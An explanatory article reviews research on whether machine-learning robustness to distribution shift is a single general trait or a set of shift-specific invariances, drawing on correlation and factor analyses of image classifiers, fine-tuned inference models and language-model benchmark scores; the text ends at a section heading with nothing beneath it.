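# Whether robustness to distribution shift is one general trait or a bundle of shift-specific invariances

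## Distribution shifts, robustness and the two explanations

A distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it is tested or used on. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays faces a distribution shift when a second hospital, with different scanners and patients, starts using it. Accuracy usually falls under a distribution shift, and robustness is a model's ability to limit that fall. Models that do well on one changed test set often do well on others. The explanation is either that robustness is a single trait, which some models have more of than others, or that it is a bundle of separate abilities that happen to occur together.

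Much of the evidence comes from image classification, the task of naming the object in a picture, where distribution shifts can differ greatly. For a model that learned to recognise animals from ordinary photographs, a tester can add random noise to every pixel of the test photographs, which obscures fine detail but leaves the animal, its pose and the scenery unchanged. The tester can also replace the photographs with drawings, which keep a cow's outline but lose most of its texture and colour, or use real photographs and change only the scenery. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the training pictures show cows on pasture and camels on desert sand, so a model may learn to label any animal on green grass a cow. The grass is a spurious attribute, a property of the input that does not cause the label but may correlate with it in training.

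Each of these changes calls for a different invariance. A model is invariant to a change in the data if its predictions, or the relation between its features and the label, stay the same when that change occurs. (Causal theory defines invariance more strictly, based on how the data were generated.) A model's predictions could be completely unaffected by pixel noise and still depend on the grass.

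### The linear trend

A model's in-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on new data drawn the same way as its training data, and its out-of-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on data that differ from the training data through a distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. Most models lost accuracy under these shifts, but their in-distribution accuracy closely predicted how much they lost.

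The line is straight only on transformed axes, for which Miller and colleagues used the probit. This converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the last two are as far apart on the axis as the first two. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, the fit on these axes had an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.997 on a second test set collected in nearly the same way, and 0.990 under artificial fog. For satellite images taken some years after the training images, R² was 0.984. Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line and rarely off it.

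A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round Gaussian clouds in a space of many dimensions. The distribution shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and also pushes them in some random direction. For a linear classifier that does not depend on that direction, Miller and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

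Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions, because in a high-dimensional space a random push is nearly at right angles to whatever direction the classifier uses. All classifiers then suffer alike, and none has any special robustness. The proof also marks out the exceptions. Extra training data that carry information about the push can lift a model above the line, and an adversary who picks the push after inspecting the models can destroy the line altogether.

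The linear trend also has exceptions. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlation between pixels as the images. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, R² was 0.40, and models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Accuracy on adversarial examples, which are images altered in tiny ways to fool a classifier, doesn't follow the trend either, because ordinary training gives little or no protection against them, however accurate the model is.

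Changes of background are a harder case, and later work questions whether the usual test sets represent them well. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a distribution shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious attributes. Under those conditions, the strong positive trend should disappear. Most popular benchmarks still show it, which suggests that they do not contain such shifts.

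Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for that kind of shift inside existing test sets by searching for subsets of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. In a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.89 over the whole out-of-distribution set and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the set. The subset had half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the other images tended to resemble the training data, with bobcats centred in daylight. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 on a subset with about three quarters of the images.

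A search for low correlations will tend to find some, so the result needs controls. The negative correlations held on models not used in the search, random subsets still showed the strong positive trend, and the most often misclassified images gave a correlation near zero. The search had less success when the shift was from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches, finding a clear reversal on less than a tenth of the images. The linear trend therefore describes averages over whole test sets, and there can still be large groups of images on which models that are more accurate before the shift do worse after it.

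### Effective robustness

Because of the trend, high out-of-distribution accuracy is not by itself a sign of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher final score, but it got there by starting higher. To separate the two things they defined effective robustness, which is out-of-distribution accuracy above what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts:

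ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

Here acc_in and acc_out are the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies of the model f, and β is the trend line for the shift. Taori and colleagues fitted β only to standard models, which had no special robustness training and no data beyond the usual training set. They transformed the accuracies with the logit, which is much like the probit.

EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, which was trained with 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It scored 80.8% on ImageNetV2, a later test set built by the same procedure. The trend predicts 79.7% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet score. The difference, 1.1 percentage points, is the model's effective robustness, a small gain for so much data.

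Positive effective robustness does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues tested networks on neighbouring video frames after adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network). On one benchmark, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy under the shift was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable networks without adversarial training. Their effective robustness was positive because it is measured against the accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy, which had fallen sharply.

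Every shift also has its own trend line, so a model has a separate effective robustness value for each shift. One network in the same study, trained on heavily distorted images, had an effective robustness of 13.2 points on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur and 11.2 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, but only 0.25 on ImageNetV2. The dispute is about how such values correlate across many models.

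### The two accounts and their predictions

According to the general-trait account, models that are robust to one shift tend to be robust to others because of one common factor, an unobserved variable inferred from the correlations among several test scores. On this account, each model has some level of the factor, and a higher level raises effective robustness on every shift, though more on some than on others. Any variation the factor doesn't explain is specific to a single shift. One proposed source of the factor is diverse pretraining data, the broad data a model learns from before training on its particular task. Another is feature richness, the number of different label-relevant features in a model's internal representation, including ones that are redundant on the training data.

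On the bundle account, robustness is a set of separate invariances, each relevant only to some shifts. A model does well under a shift if it has the invariances that the shift requires, and having one invariance is no reason to expect the model to have another.

Both accounts predict that raw out-of-distribution accuracies will correlate, since higher in-distribution accuracy raises them all. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) call this source of correlation trivial and add that there is no a priori reason why a model that copes with one shift should cope with test sets built around others. The accounts' predictions differ once the effect of in-distribution accuracy is removed, either by comparing effective robustness or by computing partial correlations. If robustness is one general trait, nearly all pairs of shifts should still correlate positively,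 whereas if it is only a bundle of invariances, the correlation should persist where two shifts test the same invariance and be close to zero or even negative elsewhere.

Interventions give a second test. A general trait implies that a change in data or training that raises the common factor will help on all shifts, while the bundle account implies that training against noise will help with noise and similar shifts. But a broad intervention can help on many shifts under either account, because a large and varied dataset may teach many invariances at once. Miller and colleagues raised this possibility after finding that pretraining on ImageNet changed the trend for wildlife camera images but not for satellite images. They conjectured that ImageNet teaches invariance to viewpoint, which is of little use when every picture is taken from directly overhead. Narrow interventions are therefore more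 informative, because a single trait is hard to reconcile with a result where removing one kind of picture from the pretraining data eliminates a model's robustness to one shift and leaves the rest intact.

The accounts also disagree about shifts that nobody has tested yet. If robustness is a general trait, the models with the highest effective robustness so far should rank near the top again. Recent results for robots show that a ranking can fail to carry over from one shift to another. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) compares DILL, a new model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, with five earlier ones. When the camera changed, DILL succeeded in 68.4% of trials and none of the others reached 11%. When the background or the lighting changed, one of the earlier models,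 OpenVLA-OFT, did better than DILL. However, these are success rates, not measures of effective robustness, and DILL's own rate stayed between 68% and 70% under all four kinds of change, much as a generally robust model's would.

### Positions in between

Robustness could also consist of a few largely independent clusters, with a common factor behind robustness to the shifts in each one. Some of the correlations that Taori and colleagues computed in 2020 fit this pattern. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to Gaussian noise correlated at 0.71 with effective robustness to small changes between video frames, but at only 0.08 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness to changes in brightness correlated more weakly with the video-frame measure (0.22) than with the ImageNetV2 measure (0.56).

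Newer models also have uneven weaknesses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models that answer written questions about images, using 133 distortions of varying kind and strength. On the more visual of two question sets, severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild glass-like blur lowered them by 8.1. Enlarging or warping the image lowered some models' scores by more than 30 points. These averages show that some shifts are harder than others for models in general, which is consistent with robustness being one general trait. The ranking of the models is better evidence on whether it is. Among the nine models in the main comparison, Molmo2-8B had the largest share of harmless mild distortions (90.5%) but also the largest single drop (33.9 points). InternVL3.5-4B had the smallest share of harmless ones (64.3%) but a smaller worst drop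 (30.5 points).

If robustness is a bundle of invariances, each one might also cover less than a whole named type of shift, such as rotation. In experiments with handwritten digits, *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that models more robust to a mild shift were not always more robust to a slightly stronger shift of the same kind. Training on strong noise protected against all weaker noise, but training on large rotations did not guarantee robustness to small ones.

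If robustness is mostly one trait, a few simple stress tests will rank candidate models even for changes that nobody foresaw. But if it is mostly a bundle of shift-specific invariances, each test predicts performance only under changes like the one it contains, so the person choosing a model has to know in advance what will be different where it is used.

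## Correlations between robustness tests for image classifiers

Researchers have tested hundreds of image classifiers on the same shifted test sets, so these models are well suited to checking whether robustness to one shift goes with robustness to others. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) came closest to a direct factor analysis, scoring 39 models on 23 measures of robustness. Besides ImageNetV2, the test sets included ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. Another, ImageNet-C, adds 15 kinds of artificial noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. Two sets of video frames each gave an ordinary accuracy score on single frames and a stricter score that counts a frame as correct only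 if the model also classifies the nearby frames correctly.

All the scores had high rank correlations with one another. Both accounts predict this, so the informative step was to remove the effect of ImageNet accuracy and analyse the remaining variation.

### What remains after ImageNet accuracy

For each test, Djolonga and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's score from its ImageNet accuracy, then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. This residual is close to effective robustness, except that they fitted the line to all 39 models, not only the standard ones. The residuals form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.

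They then ran a principal component analysis on the table. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, and each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. If one trait determines the residuals, the first component should account for much of their variance, and the later ones should capture little more than noise.

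Even in random data, the first component explains more than an equal share of the variance. For 39 models and 23 unrelated tests of equal variance, random-matrix theory predicts a share of about 13%, three times an equal share. Djolonga and colleagues therefore shuffled each test's values among the models independently, which preserved the spread of each test but broke the links between tests, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Only the first component of the real residuals explained significantly more variance than its shuffled counterpart, so in this sample the tests measured roughly one thing beyond ImageNet accuracy.

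The general-trait account predicts this result, but a single significant component can also appear when many of the tests don't contribute to it. Suppose that 15 of the 23 tests correlate at 0.6 with one another and the other eight correlate with nothing. The first component then accounts for (1 + 14 × 0.6)/23, or 41%, of the variance, and no other component is larger than chance would produce. Something like this may have happened here, since eight of the tests are whole test sets and the other 15 seem to be the separate corruption types of ImageNet-C, all applied to the same photographs. A component that mostly reflected robustness to corruption would have passed the shuffling test.

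Fitting a straight line may also have contributed to the correlations between residuals, because Djolonga and colleagues describe no transformation of the accuracies, and without one the trend usually bends. The bend is sharpest for ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the network used to select its images scored close to chance, while above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. If straight lines are fitted to tests whose trends bend the same way, the residuals rise and fall together even without shared robustness.

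### What the component could be

Pretraining data is the most obvious candidate. At least 13 of the 39 models were trained on more than ImageNet. Some used ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times as large, some used Google's much larger JFT collection, and at least one used unlabelled YouTube videos. At the other extreme, several models were trained with labels for only a tenth of ImageNet.

Mixing such groups produces correlations by itself. Suppose that a share p of the models had extra data, and that the extra data raise the residuals on two tests by d standard deviations, measured within a group. Even if the two tests are unrelated within each group, their correlation over the whole sample is

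r = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²).

With p = 1/3 and d = 2, r is 0.47.

An effect of pretraining data would be compatible with robustness being either one general trait or a bundle of shift-specific invariances. In separate experiments, Djolonga and colleagues found that larger pretraining sets reduced errors on all their shifted test sets, which is also compatible with both accounts.

Extra data did not always raise effective robustness, though. Taori and colleagues tested five networks from the BiT family, which also supplied 13 of Djolonga and colleagues' models. All five were pretrained on a larger collection than the usual ImageNet training set, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was negative: they scored between 0.31 and 1.35 points lower than their ImageNet accuracy predicts.

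A general ability to handle unfamiliar data might also help models learn new tasks. Djolonga and colleagues tested this on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, from recognising flowers to reading medical images and estimating distances in synthetic scenes. Average robustness correlated with average success on these tasks at 0.73, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score. The two abilities could differ simply because a model trains on examples of the new task but not on examples from a shifted test set.

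Some of the variation between models came from the image resolution used at test time, which can be changed after training. For most models, choosing a better resolution raised accuracy considerably on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-C, whose images have a fixed small size, the best resolution was often the one used in training. Part of a model's apparent robustness to some shifts can therefore depend on how large objects appear in its input rather than on what it learned.

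### Artificial and natural shifts

In the same year, Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to differences between real collections of photographs. If it did, testers could use computer-generated changes in place of natural shifts. Taori and colleagues calculated their correlations without the 78 standard models that define the trend line.

Robustness to corruptions and to adversarial attacks was mostly only weakly correlated with effective robustness on other datasets. For average robustness to corruptions, the correlation was 0.24 on ImageNetV2, −0.01 on ObjectNet, and 0.61 and 0.52 on single frames from two video collections. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlations were −0.05, −0.26, 0.30 and 0.36, in the same order. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two scores have in common, so corruption robustness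 accounts for about 6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 37% on the first set of video frames.

An average can hide individual tests that are useful, so Taori and colleagues also correlated effective robustness on each artificial shift with effective robustness on each natural one. The table gives five rows of their correlation matrix. Both video columns use the same collection, and the column for neighbouring frames uses the stricter score.

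| Artificial shift | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Neighbouring video frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Artistic restyling | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Weak adversarial attack | −0.05 | −0.23 | 0.28 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

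No single artificial shift predicts robustness to every natural shift. Models that resist image compression and adversarial attacks tend to give consistent answers across neighbouring video frames, but they have little or no advantage on new photographs. Robustness to blur predicts performance on ObjectNet better than robustness to compression or adversarial attacks does, but it is a worse predictor of consistency across neighbouring frames. The shifts seem to form a few clusters.

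The value of −0.64 for fog is the lowest in the matrix, and it probably comes from one group of models. Adversarially trained networks have high effective robustness on neighbouring frames, but Taori and colleagues found that they get worse at corruptions such as low contrast, which alter broad areas of an image more than its fine detail. Fog also alters broad areas more than detail. With enough adversarially trained networks in the sample, the scores for fog and neighbouring frames will correlate negatively even if they are unrelated among the other models.

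Individual coefficients in the matrix are sensitive to small changes in method. Taori and colleagues tested most corruptions with both the stored ImageNet-C image files and versions computed in memory, because file compression can affect accuracy. Robustness to Gaussian blur correlated with robustness on ObjectNet at 0.40 with the stored files and at −0.07 with the blur computed in memory. That difference is larger than many of the differences between kinds of corruption.

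Sampling error also weakens correlations, but it is unlikely to explain the low coefficients. Almost all effective robustness values on ImageNetV2 were between −1.4 and 2.1 points, and an accuracy measured on its 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point. However, for a true correlation of 0.8 to appear as 0.24, error would have to make up about 90% of the variance in one of the scores.

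### How both results can hold

The first component can explain clearly more variance than expected by chance even when no test is a good substitute for another. The eight average coefficients from Taori and colleagues have a mean of 0.21. If every pair of the 23 tests in the other study correlated at only 0.21, the first component would explain (1 + 22 × 0.21)/23, or 24%, of the variance, nearly twice the share expected by chance.

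The two studies also sampled different models, and a correlation across models depends on how the models vary as well as on what the tests have in common. The models Djolonga and colleagues tested varied widely in the amount and source of their training data, which can change many scores together. Taori and colleagues included 86 models with explicit robustness interventions, including networks each trained on a single corruption, such as fog or motion blur. Such training can raise one score without changing the others, which lowers the correlations. Taori and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which gave the lowest average coefficients, while Djolonga and colleagues did not.

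So the general-trait account describes the first sample fairly well and the second one poorly, even though both consist of ImageNet classifiers from the same period. Anyone substituting one test for another would have to check that the substitute works for the kind of model being tested.

### Patterns that change with the task

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) provide wider evidence in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned nine pretrained network architectures (trained them further on a new task) in many different ways, producing more than 31,000 models. The ten tasks ranged from recognising objects in drawings to identifying wildlife at different camera sites. All datasets within a task share the same labels. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the others in that task, giving 172 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution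 datasets.

Wenzel and colleagues computed a rank correlation for each pair of datasets and then averaged the results, giving every task the same weight. The averages form a matrix showing how well each measure predicts the others. Pooling all the models in one scatter plot would have been misleading because some pairs of datasets are easy and others hard, so the points would seem to show a trend even if there were none within any pair.

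In-distribution error predicted out-of-distribution error with an average correlation of 0.49. Error on artificially corrupted images seemed to predict it almost as well, with a correlation of 0.44. But removing the part of out-of-distribution error that in-distribution error predicts reduced the correlation for corrupted images to 0.01. This result agrees with the low coefficients for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and it covers many more kinds of data.

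The best predictor was a model's error on the other shifted datasets of the same task, and it remained informative after the same adjustment. This is good evidence that some robustness carries over from one shift to another, but it doesn't show how broadly, because datasets within a task can differ from the training data in similar ways. For example, sketches and clip art both lack the realistic texture of photographs, so for a model trained on photographs, a single invariance, to texture, could help with both.

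Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether robustness carries over between tasks. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well the nine original networks performed on the usual ImageNet shifts. These scores predicted robustness on the new tasks no better than ordinary ImageNet accuracy did. If robustness were a general trait, they should have predicted it better. However, the shift scores followed ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly among these networks, so there was very little difference in robustness apart from accuracy that could carry over.

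The relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy itself took four forms:

- On two collections of drawings, product pictures and photographs, the models lay along a clear rising curve.
- On simulated car interiors, nearly all models had almost the same in-distribution accuracy and very different out-of-distribution accuracies, so the points formed a vertical line.
- For some wildlife camera sites, every model failed after the shift, whatever its accuracy before it.
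- For other camera sites, the points formed a cloud with no clear trend.

The vertical lines are the most relevant to the dispute, because accuracy before the shift can't explain the differences after it. If some architectures were robust in general, they should have ranked highest each time. Wenzel and colleagues instead report that the order of the models seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. They give no coefficient, and chance differences between training runs could also have changed the order, but the result still counts against the view that robustness is one general trait.

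Wenzel and colleagues found no pair of datasets in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did systematically worse after the shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later found such reversals in selected subsets of test images, which doesn't conflict with the earlier result because Wenzel and colleagues looked at whole datasets.

How other measures related to out-of-distribution accuracy depended on the task. Better calibration, meaning a closer match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was associated with higher out-of-distribution accuracy on the wildlife pictures but lower accuracy on satellite images. Corruption tests were more useful for models trained on drawings or simulations and tested on photographs than for models trained on photographs and tested on drawings or simulations.

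Wenzel and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 16 measures and kept four factors. Ordinary accuracy, accuracy on corrupted images and resistance to attacks mostly loaded on one factor, while almost only the out-of-distribution measures loaded on a second. The analysis could not test whether this second factor is general robustness, because they had already averaged each out-of-distribution measure over all the shifted datasets available to a model, which removed any differences between shifts. The analysis also pooled models from all the tasks, so the second factor may partly reflect that some tasks have harder shifts than others, a problem their correlation matrix avoids.

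### Architectures with the same training data

Differences in training data complicate most of these comparisons. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided this problem by comparing 3,000 vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The 3,000 were extracted from three large networks, 1,000 from each. Each smaller network kept the weights of the parts it used and was not trained separately, so the training data and procedure were the same within each group of 1,000.

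Ho and colleagues tested these networks on eight shifted datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches and computer-generated images. In-distribution accuracy predicted the networks' ranking fairly weakly on most of them. It predicted the ranking best on ImageNet-P, which has the mildest changes.

These models covered a far smaller range of accuracies than those Miller and colleagues tested, so the result may not contradict the straight lines they found. In one group of 1,000 models, in-distribution accuracy varied by only 1.06 points, while accuracy on ImageNet-D, a set of generated images with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, varied by 9.79. A trend that is strong across a wide range of accuracies can disappear among models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy. The spread on ImageNet-D suggests that architecture alone can greatly affect robustness.

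A larger embedding dimension, the number of values that a network uses to represent each patch, was associated with higher accuracy on most of the shifts. Its correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy was generally the highest among the properties examined. The average correlation was only 0.19 for the number of layers and 0.07 for the number of attention heads, the units that relate patches to one another. A general robustness trait would need this sort of property, one that helps across many shifts. But these correlations don't control for in-distribution accuracy, which was also usually higher in larger networks. The number of parameters had an average rank correlation of 0.46 with in-distribution accuracy and 0.36 with out-of-distribution accuracy.

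ImageNet-D was also an exception when Ho and colleagues tested several quick scores meant to predict how good an architecture will be before anyone trains it. On average, the scores had modest correlations with out-of-distribution accuracy, but they all failed on ImageNet-D. Its images come from a generator, and the dataset's makers kept only the hardest ones, so that selection could explain the failure rather than a missing invariance.

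### The limits of correlational evidence

These studies have fewer independent observations than models. The 39 models of Djolonga and colleagues fall into 12 groups, and members of a group often share most of their design and training, but shuffling treats them as 39 separate cases. If all members of a group behaved identically, there would be only 12 separate cases, and the share of variance expected by chance for the first component would rise from about 13% to nearly a quarter. The true figure lies somewhere in between, so the shuffling test overstates the evidence for the component. Likewise, the 3,000 transformers come from three trained networks, and the 31,000 fine-tuned models start from nine.

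Small samples are also a problem in studies of newer kinds of model. The main comparison of vision-language models by Saxena and colleagues includes only nine. With nine models, the correlation between two distortions must be about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, even if the models are fully independent, so moderate correlations like those among the older classifiers would go undetected.

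Despite these problems, the matrices are evidence against the extreme form of each account. If one trait determined robustness to every shift, the correlations between artificial and natural shifts would not range from −0.64 to 0.84, and blur and compression would not predict such different things. But the invariances can't all be entirely separate, because a model's errors on some shifted datasets help to predict its errors on another, even after adjusting for in-distribution accuracy. A weak common factor plus several clusters fits the results better than either extreme.

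The matrices can't be used to identify what produces the common part. Models with more pretraining data also tend to be larger, train for longer and come from different laboratories, so a correlation could be due to any of these. A high correlation also doesn't mean that improving one score will improve the other. In the data of Taori and colleagues, robustness to changes in brightness was among the better predictors of robustness on ImageNetV2, but the network they trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2.

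## Correlations between test scores for language models

Language models are trained on so much text that it is often unclear which test data are new to them. One way to create a known distribution shift is to fine-tune a model on one narrow dataset and test it on other datasets for the same task. Boglioni and colleagues did this for natural language inference, which in their version is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Like the more informative studies of image classifiers, their study removes the effect of in-distribution accuracy before correlating the scores.

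### Partial correlations within a training run

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of OPT, a model family from 2022, and three sizes of OLMo2, from 2024. They trained each model on either SNLI, whose sentence pairs come from image captions, or MNLI, whose pairs come from ten genres of written and spoken English. The other dataset served as one of seven shifted test sets. Three more are fairly ordinary: SciTail uses science exam questions, WNLI depends on what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general collection. The last three are adversarial: HANS contains cases in which simple heuristics give the wrong answer, PAWS contains pairs with similar words in a different order, and ANLI contains examples that fool models, found with human help. The researchers removed all pairs labeled "neutral", which left two possible answers, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

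They measured accuracy on all eight datasets at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. For each shifted dataset they fitted a smooth curve that predicts accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. The partial correlation between two datasets is the correlation between the checkpoints' deviations from the two curves. It is positive if checkpoints that do better than predicted on one dataset also tend to do better than predicted on the other.

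No pattern held across models. The partial correlation between the same two datasets could be strongly positive in one model and negative in another. The average over all pairs did not rise with model size, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made no substantial difference.

Neither account fits this result well. A general trait would make nearly all the correlations positive, and shared invariances would make scores on some pairs of datasets correlate in every model.

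Accuracy also varied across test sets. After training on 128 SNLI examples, OPT 30B reached 96.1% in-distribution accuracy and 86.0% on MNLI, but only 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing. OLMo2 32B had a similar in-distribution accuracy (98.0%) but did better than OPT 30B on PAWS, at 69.6%, and worse on SciTail, at 60.7% compared with 76.8%. Even the 7B version of OLMo2, with an in-distribution accuracy of 90.6%, reached 64.6% on PAWS. A single robustness score therefore could not rank these models correctly on both PAWS and SciTail.

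The changing signs of the partial correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because some models never learned some of the tasks. After training on SNLI, every size of OPT scored between 48% and 53% on WNLI and PAWS. When accuracy is near chance, deviations from the curve are mostly noise and can correlate with anything else in either direction. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so a run contains fewer independent observations than checkpoints, and sizeable correlations can appear by chance. OLMo2's accuracy on the shifted datasets was also fairly stable during training, which leaves less variation to correlate.

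The design would also miss a general trait that differs between models but stays constant within a fine-tuning run. For example, better pretraining might make one model ten points more accurate than another on every shifted dataset, at the same in-distribution accuracy. Because each model's deviations are measured from its own curves, they would not include those ten points. The study therefore tests only whether robustness to different shifts rises and falls together as fine-tuning proceeds.

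Differences between models in size and overall quality can produce correlations by themselves. Boglioni and colleagues ruled this out by comparing checkpoints of the same model. But they studied only one task, with at most 128 training examples and no model larger than 32 billion parameters. Their checks for whether the models had seen the test data in pretraining were mostly inconclusive.

### General factors in benchmark scores

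Comparisons between models are much more common for general benchmarks, which test abilities such as mathematics, coding and scientific knowledge. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Twelve benchmarks had enough scores to include, and 96 model configurations had scores on all of them. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79.

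Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same shape, and found one factor. Its eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, against 1.79 for random data. The second factor had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. But its data come from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's, so it is not an independent confirmation.

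Part of this factor reflects progress over time. In Zhu's data, a curve based on release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu also extracted three factors from the benchmark scores, then subtracted the release-date trend from every score and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the size of this fall is very uncertain, and the 95% interval includes zero.

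Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 difficult tasks, from detecting sarcasm to naming the shape that a piece of code draws. The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve recalling the attributes of listed objects, and the lowest, 0.11, was between judging sports statements and solving puzzles about who is lying. Kearns then fitted a scaling law to each task to predict scores from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. Some pairs became slightly negative, but the mean only fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the correlation between tasks but not most of it.

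Other analyses find more than one factor. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. They decided how many factors to keep using a looser rule than parallel analysis and a threshold for the total variance explained, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhu's single factor.

Small factors can also help predict scores even if they don't pass a strict test. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks designed to resemble paid professional work, three factors explained 80.8% of the variation in the missing scores, compared with 77.1% for a simple average of the other benchmarks. These figures come from a linear method, which predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors. Krumdick, Wiemerslage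 and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, also found that estimating several abilities predicts scores better than estimating one. Their multi-ability method used a model's answers to 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error below 7 percentage points.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. Scores on the general factor rose steadily with model size, while scores on most of the separate factors hardly rose. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, was associated with a higher score on the factor for an instruction-following benchmark (a coefficient of 1.82)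 and a lower score on the factor for a benchmark of reasoning about stories (−1.03), although the second estimate was much less stable. A single overall score would hide such a trade-off. The benchmark names are only a rough guide to what the separate factors measure, because the more flexible structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned the questions to benchmarks at random.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for trade-offs by removing the first principal component from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. This component accounted for 90% of the variance, or 77% after Krakauer subtracted the trend with release date. After its removal, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with a mean of −0.24, which Krakauer took as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor.

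Arithmetic alone can produce that mean. When K scores have equal weights on a component, subtracting the component leaves residuals that add up to zero for each model. If these residuals also have equal variances, their average correlation has to be

r = −1/(K − 1),

which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. The weights in Krakauer's data were almost equal (0.44 to 0.46), so a mean of −0.24 is what one would expect with or without specialisation. The pattern around the mean is more informative. Two benchmarks of advanced mathematics and science still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics correlated with coding at 0.53, but these clusters rest on only 19 models.

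### Why a capability factor is not a robustness factor

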